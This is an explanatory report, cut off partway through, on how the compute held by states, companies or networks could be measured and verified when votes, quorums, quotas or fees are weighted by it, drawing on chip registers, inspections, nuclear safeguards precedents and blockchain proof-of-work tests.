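# Verifying available compute when AI actors are weighted by it

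## What it means to weight AI actors by compute

Compute is the computing power that people use to train and run AI systems. A compute-weighted scheme gives each AI actor votes, quotas or duties in proportion to the compute it has available. The actor may be a state, a company, an operator on a shared network or, in more speculative writing, an AI system. Shareholders' meetings and development banks already weight votes by money in the same way. Most of the difficulty with a compute-weighted scheme comes from measuring compute instead of money. A bank has its own records of each member's contribution, but nobody has a complete record of the world's AI chips, who controls them, or whether they are switched on.

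An actor's available compute consists of the chips that are installed, powered and under its control for the period used to set its weight. Chips on order or still in crates do not count.

### Units and the formula

FLOP (floating-point operations) measures the total arithmetic in a piece of work, such as training one model. FLOP/s measures speed, the number of operations a chip can do each second. Weights are normally based on speed because they concern the compute an actor has, not the work it has already done. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), uses both quantities. It forbids training runs above 10^24 FLOP and leaves clusters of up to 16 Nvidia H100 chips unmonitored. An H100 does at most 989 trillion operations a second in the common 16-bit number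 format, so 16 of them running at that speed would take about two years to reach 10^24 FLOP.

Because AI chips differ in speed, a count that mixes them needs a common unit. The usual choice is the H100-equivalent: a chip half as fast as an H100 counts as half of one. MIRI's draft also expresses the unit in Total Processing Performance (TPP), a score that US export rules use:

TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length

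MacTOPS stands for trillions of multiply-and-add steps per second, and the factor of 2 counts the multiplication and the addition separately. The H100's score is 2 × 494.5 × 16 = 15,824. The formula includes bit length because many chips run twice as fast on numbers half as long, and multiplying by it gives such a chip the same score in either format.

Measuring compute by speed leaves out other things that affect training, including memory and networking. According to the draft's own notes, memory matters in training, but less than operations per second. Networking matters because a thousand chips joined by fast cables in one building can train models that the same chips would struggle to train if they were scattered across a hundred offices, yet both sets get the same score.

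With a unit in hand, the weight of actor i is its compute divided by everyone's:

w_i = C_i / (C_1 + C_2 + … + C_n)

The size of the unit cancels out of this fraction. If Anyone Builds It's *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations* puts the H100 at 990 trillion operations a second instead of 989, which could matter to the owner of a cluster right at the 16-chip limit but doesn't affect anyone's share. Errors in the conversion rates between types of chip would distort the shares. If the parties credit a chip with 0.6 of an H100 when it does the work of 0.8, its owners lose credit for a quarter of the compute it provides. Since the denominator includes every actor's compute, an error in one figure changes everyone's weight.

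### Votes, quorums, quotas and fees

A weight can serve four purposes. It can set voting power, so that an actor with 30% of the compute casts 30% of the votes. It can define a quorum, the share that must take part before a decision counts or a treaty enters into force. The Paris Agreement on climate change used a similar rule based partly on emissions, and took effect once at least 55 parties, accounting for at least 55% of greenhouse gas emissions, had joined. A weight can also set quotas on how much compute an actor may have or buy, or determine how much of a shared bill each actor pays.

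Most writing on verifying compute is about limiting it. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023) is an early example, with thresholds for dangerous AI that the parties would enforce and revise. Nobody wrote this literature with voting in mind, and some of its conclusions reverse when having more compute means having more votes.

### Why anyone would choose compute

*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) makes what has become the standard case for governing AI through compute. Data, algorithms and trained models are easy to copy and share, but chips are physical objects that an owner can stop others from using. A large AI project is hard to miss because it needs thousands of chips, in buildings that draw a great deal of power. A small number of companies dominate the key steps in making those chips. The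 paper also describes computing power as "easily measured, reported, and verified". It is about monitoring, steering and restraining AI development, but anything that is easy to count for those purposes is also easy to count when allocating votes.

"Verified" is too strong a word, though. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) finds that the international proposals are still at a conceptual or early negotiating stage, and that they depend on tools that do not yet exist at the quality that governance needs, such as on-chip meters that record how much computing a chip has done. Anyone can look up the speed of an H100, but not how many H100s a given company is running this month.

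A second attraction is that compute roughly tracks influence over AI, since the most capable models require the most compute. Forethought's *An overview of some international organisations, with their voting structures* finds that weighted voting also makes it easier to recruit powerful states; the International Seabed Authority, which lacked it, failed to bring in the United States. The overview lists two drawbacks of weighted voting, lower compliance and a higher risk that strong members exploit weak ones. Both would probably be severe if votes were weighted by compute, because a country with no large data centre would have almost no say.

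An actor's weight is a fair but rough guide to whether it can build the largest general models. MIRI's draft cites an estimate that, as methods improve, the operations needed to train a model to a given level of ability fall by a factor of three each year. A company that kept a year's lead in methods to itself could therefore train as capable a model with 100,000 chips as a rival could with 300,000, yet the formula would give the rival three times the weight. Weight is a poor guide to who can do harm because, according to Sastry and colleagues, narrow systems, for instance in military use, can be dangerous on very little compute.

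A more philosophical argument starts from how easily software can be copied. *Sharing the World with Digital Minds* (Shulman and Bostrom, 2020) considers AI systems with moral status, which it calls digital minds. They could be copied quickly and exactly wherever there is hardware to run them, so they could soon outnumber humans. If they became a vast majority, ordinary democratic principles would entitle them to political control. Shulman and Bostrom then imagine that humans could duplicate themselves in the same way. They expect that constitutions would change to stop elections from going to whoever could afford the most "voting-clones", and they suggest, as one possible change, that a creator share its own vote with its copies. *Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society* (Bostrom and Shulman, 2023) argues that once somebody can mass-produce minds that reliably support any cause,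 society must either modify one-person-one-vote or regulate the production. It adds that copies from illegal mass replication might face limits on their political power.

Neither work proposes votes by compute, which takes a further step of arithmetic. Suppose an AI system runs on an amount of compute C, out of a total T, and then splits into n copies that each run on C/n. The head count rises from 1 to n, but the group's total weight is n × (C/n)/T, which is still C/T. A company likewise gains no weight by posing as a hundred companies, which computer scientists call a Sybil attack. Head counts of AI systems are also rather arbitrary. Shulman and Bostrom note that extra hardware can make a digital mind think faster, at a cost that at first rises roughly in proportion to the speed, so the same machines might run one fast mind or ten slow ones.

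Making copies share one vote has this neutrality as well, but officials would then have to trace who copied whom, whereas a compute weight only requires them to count chips. Weighting by compute stops actors from multiplying their votes for free, but a rich actor can still buy more votes by buying more chips. Shulman and Bostrom raised a similar objection to contests that go to whoever can pay for the most copies.

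### What exists and what is only proposed

At least one organisation already votes by compute. Gonka is a blockchain network whose members, called Hosts, contribute chips to run AI models for paying users. According to Gonka's *FAQ*, only Hosts vote, and their votes are proportional to the compute that the network has checked through a test called Proof-of-Compute. After the network's first 180 epochs (about six months), however, only 20% of a Host's weight is active automatically. The other 80% becomes active in proportion to the coins the Host locks up as a deposit, part of which the network can confiscate for false results or downtime. A Host with a tested weight of 1,000 that posts half the required deposit therefore votes with 200 + ½ × 800 = 600. The network also distributes new coins by active weight, so a Host with more checked compute has more income as well as more votes.

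This is unusual even among blockchains. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026), a survey, describes voting in proportion to coins held as the main method in such organisations, and lists Bittensor, another network for distributed AI training, among those that use it. Gonka gives no votes for coins alone. A participant with compute but no coins still gets votes, but after the early period they carry only a fifth of the full weight.

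Proposals for states look quite different. Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) is a working note on a joint project to build artificial general intelligence, AI that could do essentially all economically useful human tasks more cheaply than people. It weights votes by equity, the share of the project that a country has paid for. The United States would hold 52% and the other founding members 15% between them. Another 10% would go to countries that agree to stop training their own frontier models, and 23% would be for sale to later members, although companies that bought some would get no votes. Most decisions would need a simple majority, which the United States could supply alone. Major ones, such as the release of a model, would need two thirds of the votes and the agreement of two thirds of the founders. Half of the project's data centres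 would be in the United States, but compute has no bearing on the votes.

The draft treaties that would restrict AI do not use compute for voting either. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* gives decisions to a council that at first consists of the United States and China, each with a veto. *If Anyone Builds It* gives each party one vote, sets the quorum at a majority of the parties, and divides costs using a scale derived from the United Nations' own. CFG's *Enhancing Global AI Governance through Compute Resource Management* would have owners report the location and capacity of large clusters to a global registry. Those reports could be used to weight votes, but the proposal does not tie votes to them. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) reports that the Council of Europe's convention, a binding treaty on AI, enters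 into force after five ratifications, at least three of them by the Council's member states. No known treaty proposal gives states votes in proportion to their compute, or makes its entry into force depend on how much compute the ratifying states have.

Governments have come closest to weighting AI actors by compute with import quotas. In January 2025 the US Bureau of Industry and Security, which runs American export controls, published the AI Diffusion Rule. The rule sorted countries into three tiers and capped the advanced chips that most countries in the middle tier could import. The cap was about 790 million units of total processing performance (TPP) per country through 2027, or just under 50,000 H100s. The rule measured chips by their compute but did not weight countries by it, since the basic cap was the same for each of these countries regardless of how much compute it already owned.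 In May 2025, days before most of the requirements were due to apply, the bureau announced that it would rescind the rule.

### Three actors and a false declaration

In this example, three members, A, B and C, declare their compute, and their votes are weighted by the amounts they declare. A decision needs more than half of the weighted votes, and B has exaggerated its compute.

| Actor | Declared (H100-equivalents) | Weight on paper | Real | True weight |
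|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 500,000 | 50% | 500,000 | 58.8% |
| B | 300,000 | 30% | 150,000 | 17.6% |
| C | 200,000 | 20% | 200,000 | 23.5% |

A actually has a majority by itself, but under the reported figures it needs a partner, and B and C together can block whatever it wants. B gains about 12 percentage points by reporting chips it doesn't have. Roughly 9 of those points come from A and 3.5 from C, which reported its compute truthfully.

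In general, an actor with a true weight w that overstates its compute by d increases its weight by d × (1 − w)/(T + d), where T is the true total. Because of the factor (1 − w), the same overstatement gains a small actor more weight than a large one. If A, rather than B, had falsely claimed 150,000 extra chips, it would have gained only about 6 percentage points.

Whether a lie changes any decision depends on the voting rule. Under a two-thirds rule, B's exaggeration would change nothing, because A needs the support of either one of the other two actors under both the declared and the true weights. Under simple majority, A gains a majority if B has even one chip fewer than the 300,000 it declared. Even an inspector who could measure B's stock to within 5%, which would be a very good result, could not confirm that B has enough chips to deny A a majority.

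### Votes need a minimum, caps and fees a maximum

B overstated its compute because more compute brought more votes. If the weights instead set each actor's share of a $100 million bill, B would have a reason to understate it. B would owe $17.6 million for its real 150,000 chips. If it reported only 50,000, its share would fall to $6.7 million and A's would rise from $58.8 million to $66.7 million.

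When votes are weighted by compute, B gains by overstating its compute, so the verifier must establish a minimum, that B has at least as much as it claims. Under caps and fees, B gains by understating its compute, and the verifier must establish a maximum, that B has no more than it admits. B will help establish a minimum, since each chip it proves it has adds to its vote, and the verifier can disregard any chips B fails to show. The verifier must still check the chips B does show, because they might be borrowed. B has no reason to help establish a maximum, which requires the verifier to rule out hidden chips, and B can't prove that it has no hidden chips by showing the ones it admits to.

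Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) explain in *How to Catch a GPU* that enforcing a cap requires finding every facility above the threshold. They cite counts by the research institute Epoch AI, which traces 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them. Epoch attributes another 1.12 million to China without naming owners, and the remaining 3.36 million belong to a mix of smaller known companies and unknown ones. Chips without a known owner are a serious gap for a cap, but in a voting scheme their owners can come forward or go without a vote. MIRI's draft argues that the danger comes from the absolute number of unmonitored chips, not their share of the stock. A vote depends only on shares among those who claim a vote, so a finding that hidden chips defeat a cap does not by itself count against a compute-weighted vote.

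Verifying a quorum requires both bounds. Suppose that a treaty takes effect when states with 60% of the world's compute have ratified it, and that A and B ratify while C stays out. On the true figures above, A and B have 76.5%. But if C had another 300,000 hidden chips, A and B's share would be 650,000 out of 1,150,000, or 56.5%, and the treaty should not be in force. The verifier therefore needs a minimum for the states that joined and a maximum for the state that did not, even though that state has accepted no inspections.

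Quotas can encourage actors to either overstate or understate their compute. A flat ceiling encourages them to hide chips. An allowance proportional to what each actor already owns encourages them to inflate the first declaration, which sets the allowance, and to understate every later one.

Using one declaration of compute to set both votes and fees is unlikely to keep the declaration honest. Suppose each percentage point of weight is worth v to B in votes and costs it f in fees. B's net benefit per point is then v − f, whatever its weight. If the votes are worth more to B than the fees, it will exaggerate its compute as far as it dares, and if they are worth less, it will hide as much as it can. The verifier may not know which to look for, because only B knows what the votes are worth to it. Equity votes of the kind Forethought describes avoid this problem because they are allocated by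 payment. A member that has paid for 5% of the project owns 5% of it, so nobody has to inspect a data centre to verify its share.

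## The case for declared capacity, checked by registers and inspections

Votes weighted by equity can rely on a project's own accounts, but for compute somebody has to create the accounts first. The most familiar method is the one tax offices use, in which each actor files a declaration and an authority compares it with other people's records and inspects some of the premises.

Supporters of this approach start from the supply chain. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, estimate that fewer than 20 plants fabricate cutting-edge AI chips. Makers already give their chips serial numbers and keep records of whom they sell to. An actor that wants credit for 150,000 chips it doesn't own must therefore make up 150,000 serial numbers or claim numbers that belong to somebody else. An official would find either lie by comparing the declaration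 with the makers' records.

Declarations can be useful even when the authority distrusts the people who file them. Baker (2023), in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, points out that a duty to report forces a dishonest state to tell detailed lies, which are easier to disprove than vague ones. If Russia had to report the number of long-range missiles at each base, a rival could disprove a false figure with as little as one visit, whereas refuting a false national total would require knowing about many bases. States also contradict themselves. Syria told nuclear inspectors it had bought large quantities of the mineral barite to shield hospital radiotherapy rooms, but the shipping documents gave the purpose as acid filtration.

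### From a declaration to a count

Verification starts with an inventory of existing chips. Under *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, everyone with a cluster above the 16-chip limit would report it to their national authorities. The authorities would then obtain several years of sales records from chip makers such as Nvidia and Huawei and from server manufacturers, and look for buyers who had reported too little. The draft argues that even secret government projects probably bought their chips through a traceable channel. The procedure is meant for a ban, where the concern is underreporting, but the same comparison also exposes an actor that reports more chips than it bought.

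The inventory is probably the hardest step. Scher and Thiergart note that millions of AI chips are already in use and that, as far as they know, nobody has tracked them centrally. Checking declarations against the world total would not help much. It would expose a lie only if the declared chips outnumbered all those ever made, and the Epoch AI counts cited earlier leave 3.36 million chips with a mix of smaller and unknown owners. That is more than 20 times the 150,000 chips that B invented in the three-actor example, so B's lie could easily go undetected. The authority therefore has to match each chip to its owner.

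A chip register does this. For each chip it holds a serial number, a type, an owner and a location, and officials update it whenever someone sells, moves or scraps the chip. They can then work out how many chips an actor ought to have:

expected stock = previous stock + purchases − sales − chips scrapped or lost

Suppose B starts the year with 150,000 chips, buys 20,000 and sells 5,000. Some chips also fail. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) cites a study of 1,056 Nvidia chips at an American supercomputing centre, which replaced about 0.45% of them a year. At that rate B loses 675 chips, which leaves an expected stock of 164,325. If B declares 300,000, it has to explain where the other 135,675 came from.

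In a voting scheme, the register's most important task may be to stop two actors from claiming the same chip. A seller wants to keep voting with chips it has sold, and the buyer wants to start voting with them at once. If both must confirm a sale before the register changes, each has a reason to correct the other. They would have no such reason under a cap on compute, because neither would want the chips counted as its own.

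A chip's chain of custody is the trail of documents that follows it from the factory to the rack. In Avellar and Grunewald's account of enforcing US export controls, an auditor compares the export licence with the invoice and purchase order, then checks the carrier's tracking data and the bill of lading, and finally sees whether the quantities match the receiving warehouse's log. They rate the method's effectiveness as low. Sellers can forge documents and hide behind shell companies, and many chips pass through small resellers in several countries, so Avellar and Grunewald consider it infeasible to follow every chip and would trace a random sample. The trail should be easier to follow in a voting scheme, because the owner wants credit for the chips and can be asked to supply the papers. An owner who bought through an obscure reseller and kept no receipts would have trouble documenting the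 chips, even if they were real.

### Counting on site

Inspectors check whether chips are in their recorded locations. In Avellar and Grunewald's procedure, the company first sends a list of serial numbers, a map of its server racks and the names of the staff who will meet the inspectors. The inspectors then check the staff's credentials, choose a random sample of chips and compare their serial numbers with the list. They photograph what they find and file a report noting any discrepancies.

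Sampling makes this much cheaper than it sounds. Suppose half of the 300,000 chips on B's list don't exist. Each time the inspectors pick a serial number at random and ask to see the chip, they have a one-in-two chance of exposing B, and B would survive ten such requests only about once in a thousand attempts. In general, if a fraction f of the list is false, the chance that B survives n requests is

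(1 − f)^n

If 1% of the listed chips are missing, inspectors need about 300 requests to have a 95% chance of catching at least one. That number is almost the same for a list of 3 million chips as for a list of 300,000.

Sampling has two limits. One per cent of B's list is 3,000 chips, but a single missing chip would give A its majority. And inspectors can sample only from a list, so sampling cannot detect chips that an actor has left off it.

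It also relies on the sampled chips being genuine. In 2026, US prosecutors indicted three men affiliated with the server maker Super Micro for allegedly conspiring to smuggle chips to China. As Avellar and Grunewald recount, the scheme used non-working replica servers, with manufacturer's labels and serial-number stickers, to replace equipment that had already left for China. One defendant allegedly posed as an assistant from the facility's law firm during the inspection. The aim was to convince an inspector that the chips were still there, as B would need to do to keep its extra votes. Avellar and Grunewald recommend that inspectors test whether equipment works and check the labels for signs of tampering. A stronger check is to switch a chip on and ask for an attestation, a message signed with the secret key inside the chip, which a non-working replica can't produce. This takes longer, so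 they suggest using serial numbers to screen and attestation to confirm.

A count is valid only for the day inspectors make it. An operator with two sites could show inspectors 50,000 chips at one, move the chips overnight and present them again at the other. Inspecting both sites at once would prevent this, as would seals and cameras. Baker describes how the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects civil nuclear sites, puts material in containers that reveal tampering or keeps it in view of its own cameras. If nobody has touched the material since the last visit, the old count still holds. The United States and the Soviet Union went further at three missile assembly sites. Each sent monitors to live nearby, watch the perimeter and check any vehicle large enough to carry a banned missile. For data centres, Scher and Thiergart propose jointly watched exits and cameras trained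 on the chips.

The IAEA requires states to hand over the floor plans of nuclear facilities. Its inspectors check the plans during and after construction by looking, measuring and comparing satellite images, and sometimes with equipment that can detect alterations to a room or hidden rooms underground. Inspectors enforcing a cap would search a data centre this way for chips the owner had concealed, whereas in a voting scheme they would mainly look for a back door through which the owner could carry chips out and present them again elsewhere.

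Inspectors can also check declared capacity against electricity use. Scher and Thiergart put the power draw of 100,000 H100s at about 130 megawatts. At full load, B's declared 300,000 chips would therefore need about 390 megawatts, while its actual 150,000 would need only about 195. An inspector with access to the meter should notice the difference if B claims that all its chips are busy. Scher and Thiergart warn that the comparison becomes difficult where a building mixes old chips with new ones, or AI chips with ordinary computers.

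### What could start now

Most of this procedure depends more on getting permission than on technology. In November 2024, Scher and Thiergart estimated how long various verification methods would take to prepare, and those most important for a simple count were among the quickest.

| Method | Estimated preparation time | Does it need new hardware? |
|---|---|---|
| Register of chip owners and locations | Under 1 year | No |
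| On-site count with identity checks | Under 1 year | No |
| Jointly monitored fences and exits | Under 2 years | No new chips |
| Remote location checks by timed signals | 2–4 years | Possibly, if current chips don't protect their keys well enough |
| Tamper-evident chips and packaging | 1–5 years | Yes, though some versions could be fitted to existing chips |

MIRI's 2026 *Summary* of the same research still lists physical inspection among the methods that inspectors could use almost immediately. High-tech methods take longer because they require designing hardware and installing it on a very large number of chips. One proposal is a sealed box that holds an AI chip next to a small secure processor, which would report the chip's location and disable the chip if anyone tampered with it. Scher and Thiergart allow one to two years to develop such a box and another year to mass-produce it and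 fit it to existing chips. Building the same functions into new AI chips would take even longer to have much effect, because a new generation takes more than a year to become a large part of the world's stock.

Two larger studies reach more pessimistic conclusions about what is possible today, mainly because they address a harder problem. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, set out six layers of verification. One uses security features inside the chips, and two use separate devices that either intercept the data chips exchange or measure things such as power use. The other three rely on whistleblowers, interviews with staff, and national intelligence agencies. These three could provide some assurance with little preparation, but the technical layers will probably be open to evasion until researchers solve a long list of problems. Harack, Trager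 and colleagues, in *Verification for International AI Governance*, likewise judge that states could not verify rules on data-centre computations today but could after five years of serious effort.

Both studies are about verifying which model the chips are training, what data it is trained on, and whether the results of safety tests are authentic. Harack and colleagues call the difficulty of making credible claims about computations the central challenge. A voting scheme requires verifying only that the chips exist, that they work, and who controls them. An operator can demonstrate the first two without opening its code to a foreign inspector. Who controls the chips is less clear when one company owns them and another rents them.

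A voting scheme also avoids much of the trouble with small sites. Harack and colleagues assume that developers will learn to train large models across many scattered data centres, so a cap would have to reach small facilities as well as large ones. MIRI's draft would move clusters of fewer than 1,000 H100-equivalents into a manageable number of monitored buildings. In a voting scheme, the owner of 500 chips can decide whether the extra voting weight is worth an inspection.

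The remaining obstacle is political, because states may not want foreign inspectors in buildings that hold military or commercial secrets. Baker answers that states have accepted comparable intrusions before. Nearly all states agreed to disclose the locations of their nuclear energy facilities, and the United States and the Soviet Union told each other where their nuclear weapon bases were. His rough calculations put the direct cost of inspecting AI data centres at or below what states already accept for nuclear inspections. But those states believed they were preventing nuclear war, and it is far less certain that they would accept as much for the sake of an accurate vote. In a voting scheme, however, a state that refused inspection could lose its voting weight.

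### Declarations in practice

The United States nearly had a national system for declaring AI compute. In October 2023 President Biden signed Executive Order 14110, which required the Commerce Department to make companies report any cluster with a theoretical maximum above 10^20 operations per second, along with its location and total computing power. That threshold equals about 101,000 H100s in the 16-bit format, or half as many in an 8-bit format. In 2024 the department proposed a rule requiring quarterly reports, but President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, before the rule was final.

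Even if the reporting duty had survived, it would have been a poor basis for votes. It applied to each cluster separately, and a cluster had to be in a single data centre. A company with 500,000 H100s, as many as A has in the example, could have spread them over 25 sites of 20,000 and reported none. That gap was tolerable in a rule meant to alert the government to the largest training projects, but a voting scheme has to add up everything an actor owns.

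A narrower American rule requires more detail. Under a Bureau of Industry and Security programme, approved foreign data centres can receive advanced chips without a separate licence for each shipment. According to Avellar and Grunewald, these data centres must keep inventory logs and report twice a year. Such logs are close to what a chip register needs, but importers outside the programme do not have to keep them. The bureau's export records show how many chips a buyer has received over time, not how many it still has.

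Declarations twice a year may also be too infrequent. The United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) reports that the computing resources used to train frontier AI have doubled roughly every six months for the past decade. An actor's stock of chips probably grows more slowly, because developers have also trained for longer and used their chips more efficiently. But if a stock doubled in six months, the last declaration would cover only half the actor's chips by the time the next one was due.

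Other reporting laws mostly cover energy use. Since 2024 the European Union has required operators of data centres above 500 kilowatts to report on their energy performance, but these reports give little indication of how many AI chips a data centre contains. A US Senate bill of July 2026 would apply to data centres demanding at least 25 megawatts. King & Spalding's *From Voluntary Engagement to Mandatory Access* (2026) explains that owners would have to disclose electricity and water use each year and federal agencies would publish the figures. Twenty-five megawatts could run about 19,000 H100s, but the bill covers large data centres whether or not they do AI work. Its companion bill concerns government access to new models. Neither bill would require a company to declare its total compute, and the law firm thought them unlikely to pass in their current form before the session ended.

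The TOP500, a twice-yearly list of the world's fastest supercomputers, is a discouraging precedent for voluntary reporting. It relies on owners to submit their results. China once had more machines on the list than any other country, but its supercomputing centres have largely stopped submitting new ones. Specialists believe that at least two Chinese machines fast enough for the top of the list were never listed. The usual explanation is that American sanctions made publicity dangerous.

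### Sites that nobody declared

The main objection to this approach comes from the history of nuclear inspections. Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, states without nuclear weapons declare their nuclear material, and the IAEA checks the declarations. As Baker recounts, the original system concentrated on declared facilities and repeatedly failed to detect undeclared ones. Iraq nearly built a nuclear weapon while accepting inspections. Avellar and Grunewald blame the failure partly on inspections that mechanically confirmed what the state had reported.

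Inspectors had little chance to do better because, in practice, the rules let them request a special inspection elsewhere in the country only when they already had credible evidence of a violation. After Iraq, many states accepted an Additional Protocol that lets inspectors visit nearly any location. Baker finds no known major failure of this stronger system, but he also knows of at most a few serious attempts to cheat the strongest systems.

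Inspectors with wider powers still have to know where to look. Baker examined the four countries in which the IAEA investigated what turned out to be undeclared nuclear facilities. The agency's ordinary procedures were not the first to find the site in any of them. In Syria, North Korea and Iran, the investigation began mainly or entirely with tips from intelligence agencies. In Iraq, the UN Security Council gave inspectors exceptional powers after the country's defeat in the Gulf War.

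Hidden chips would probably be harder to find than hidden uranium. Uranium is relatively rare and gives off radiation, whereas a stolen AI chip looks much like any other computer part from a distance. Scher and Thiergart think a search for secret data centres might work for very large ones, perhaps those with more than 50,000 AI chips, but they would not rely mainly on it for verification. They would instead track chips from the factory so that officials notice when some go missing. *There is no need for mutually trusted chips*, a draft design for checking what chips compute, describes the problem of unknown data centres as very important but leaves it out of scope.

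### Whether a voting scheme can ignore hidden chips

Supporters of declared capacity can reply that an actor loses votes by hiding chips. If C in the three-actor example declared only 100,000 of its 200,000 chips while A and B reported truthfully, its weight would fall from 23.5% to 13.3%.

The nuclear record is also better for declared sites, which are the part of the problem that a vote depends on. Baker finds no case in which a state tried to divert a significant quantity of material from a declared facility under the IAEA's comprehensive safeguards. A state that removes fuel and leaves dummy containers behind is claiming material it no longer has on the site, which is the same kind of lie as B's. This is encouraging but weak evidence. If no state tried, the system may have deterred them all, or they may have found it easier to build in secret. Building in secret would not help an actor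 that wants more votes, because secret chips earn none, so inspectors of a voting scheme should expect more attempts to fool them at declared sites.

Hidden chips can still affect a vote if their owner chooses when to reveal them. Suppose A appears to hold a 58.8% majority, but C secretly has another 300,000 chips. Just before an important decision, C declares them and passes every inspection. A's weight drops to 43.5%, and B and C can now outvote it. The scheme could prevent this by counting chips only after they have been on the register for, say, six months, but honest owners would also have to wait for their new chips to count.

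The loss of votes does not reliably deter actors from hiding chips when the same declaration also sets fees or caps. With fees, C will hide chips whenever the saving is worth more to it than the votes. Caps are worse. If no actor may have more than 150,000 chips, C must either give up 50,000 of its 200,000 or hide them. Hiding them sacrifices no votes, because C could not lawfully keep them anyway, so the loss of votes deters C only from hiding the 150,000 chips it is allowed to have.

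Chips are also valuable outside the scheme. Their owner can train models on them, rent them out or use them for military work, and may care more about secrecy than any reward for openness. The Chinese supercomputing centres gave up the prestige of a place on TOP500, and a government might be just as willing to give up some votes to keep its chips secret.

This matters most when the members vote on AI itself. Suppose they use their compute-weighted votes to ban training runs above 10^24 FLOP, the limit in MIRI's draft. If C had 100,000 hidden H100s, it could exceed that limit in about three hours at full speed. The members would therefore have to search for hidden chips to enforce the ban, even though they could hold the vote without such a search.

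## The case for counting only compute proven on a public ledger

A voting scheme could also do without declarations and inspectors. An actor would get weight only for its proven capacity, the compute it has shown by completing a task that needs it, and the evidence would go on a public ledger where anyone could check it. Neither hidden nor invented chips would earn any weight. In the three-actor example, B would get credit only for the work its chips finished during the test, whatever it declared.

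### One CPU, one vote

Bitcoin has worked in roughly this way since 2009. Its pseudonymous inventor, Satoshi Nakamoto, wanted strangers to agree on a single record of payments without anyone keeping a list of members. Nakamoto's 2008 paper, *Bitcoin: A Peer-to-Peer Electronic Cash System*, proposes counting votes by computation, which it describes as "one-CPU-one-vote". Counting them by internet address would have favoured whoever could get the most addresses.

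Bitcoin's voters, the miners, compete to add the next block of payments to the ledger. A miner combines its block with a trial number, or nonce, and runs both through a hash function, which turns any input into a random-looking number. The block is valid only if the result is below a target. Nobody knows a better method than trying one nonce after another, so a miner with 10% of the world's hashing speed finds about 10% of the blocks. Checking a solution takes a single hash. When two versions of the ledger conflict, miners extend the one that took more work to produce.

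Miners don't report their speed, but anyone can estimate the total from the ledger. Each block carries a difficulty, D, and finding a block takes about D × 2^32 hashes on average. If miners found N blocks in t seconds, their combined speed, or hash rate, was roughly

hash rate = N × D × 2^32 / t

At a difficulty of 100 trillion and the intended pace of one block every ten minutes, Bitcoin miners together compute about 7 × 10^20 hashes a second. Bitcoin's software resets the difficulty every 2,016 blocks, or about two weeks, to keep to that pace.

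Miners find blocks at random, so the estimate is imprecise. If they are expected to find N blocks in a period, the actual number will typically differ by about √N. The error is therefore about 12 blocks, or 8%, over a day, when 144 blocks are expected, and about 2% over two weeks. The estimate is much worse for a small miner. A miner with 1% of the hash rate should find about 20 blocks in two weeks, give or take 4.5, so its measured share would typically be off by about a fifth.

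Miners also use their blocks to signal that they are ready for changes to Bitcoin's rules. Under a procedure called BIP 9, a miner that is ready for a change sets one bit in every block it finds. If at least 95% of the blocks in a two-week period (1,916 of 2,016) carry the signal, the change locks in and takes effect one period later. If no period reaches the threshold before a deadline, the proposal lapses.

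Luck can also affect the outcome. The rule tolerates 100 blocks per period without the signal. A miner with 5.5% of the hash rate that refuses to signal would find about 111 blocks on average, enough to stop the change. But in about one period in six it would find 100 or fewer, and the change would go through.

The count on the ledger doesn't settle everything, either. In 2017, miners' support for a Bitcoin change called SegWit stayed far below the required 95% for months. A group of users then announced that from 1 August their software would reject any block that didn't signal support for it, and miners locked in the change that month. People still dispute how much the threat mattered, but miners depend on others to accept their blocks.

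"One-CPU-one-vote" has not described Bitcoin for a long time. Miners now use specialised chips that only compute hashes, and ordinary computers have practically no chance of competing with them. Most miners also join pools, which combine their members' work and share the income. The pool's operator usually assembles the block, and so decides what it signals. The ledger therefore shows the pool's share of the work but reveals little about who owns the machines. It also doesn't measure AI compute, since a Bitcoin chip can't train a model, so a ledger for AI actors needs a test that suits AI chips.

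### Everyone has to take the test at once

A result from John Douceur's *The Sybil Attack* (2002) applies to any such test. Douceur considered a network with no central authority to check identities, in which participants test each other's resources, for instance by setting puzzles. If all identities take the test at the same time, an actor with ten times the minimum resources can pass as at most ten participants. If they take it one after another, an actor can reuse a single machine for each new identity and create as many as it likes.

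Using more names doesn't increase an actor's weight in a compute-weighted scheme unless the same chips are counted twice. If B tested its 150,000 chips for one account in the morning and for another in the afternoon, it would get credit for 300,000. Inspectors face the same problem when an operator moves chips between two sites overnight.

Douceur notes that storage differs from computing speed because a tester can keep storage occupied by repeatedly asking for the same data, whereas a processor is free for the next test as soon as it finishes the last one. He thought it unrealistic to expect a large network to coordinate its tests without a central authority. Blockchains have since made this easier by giving every participant a shared clock and a shared starting signal.

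A network that relies on what machines report about themselves can badly overcount them. io.net rents out GPUs (graphics processors, which do most AI work) that belong to many owners. In April 2024, about 1.8 million fake GPUs tried to connect to it. After a security update, the number of active connections fell from 600,000 to 10,000. The update also cut off genuine machines, so 10,000 was not a reliable count of the real ones. But a scheme that had allocated votes by connected GPUs the day before the update would have been nearly worthless.

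io.net later added proof-of-work puzzles and memory checks. A timed puzzle tests whether a machine calculates as fast as the model of GPU it claims to be, and a memory check tests whether it has as much memory as that model should. Together they make it much harder to pass off a cheap gaming card as an H100. Unless every machine takes them at once, though, a real H100 could still answer for several accounts in turn.

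### How Gonka tests for AI compute

Gonka, the network whose hosts vote by tested compute, published a more ambitious design in 2025. *Transformer-Based Proof-of-Work*, by Gadaev, Liberman and colleagues, keeps Bitcoin's search for rare outputs but replaces the hash function with a transformer, the kind of neural network behind language models. All hosts take the test during the same short period, called a "sprint".

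1. The network derives a random number, the sprint seed, from the latest state of its blockchain. Every host gets the same seed, and none can know it in advance.
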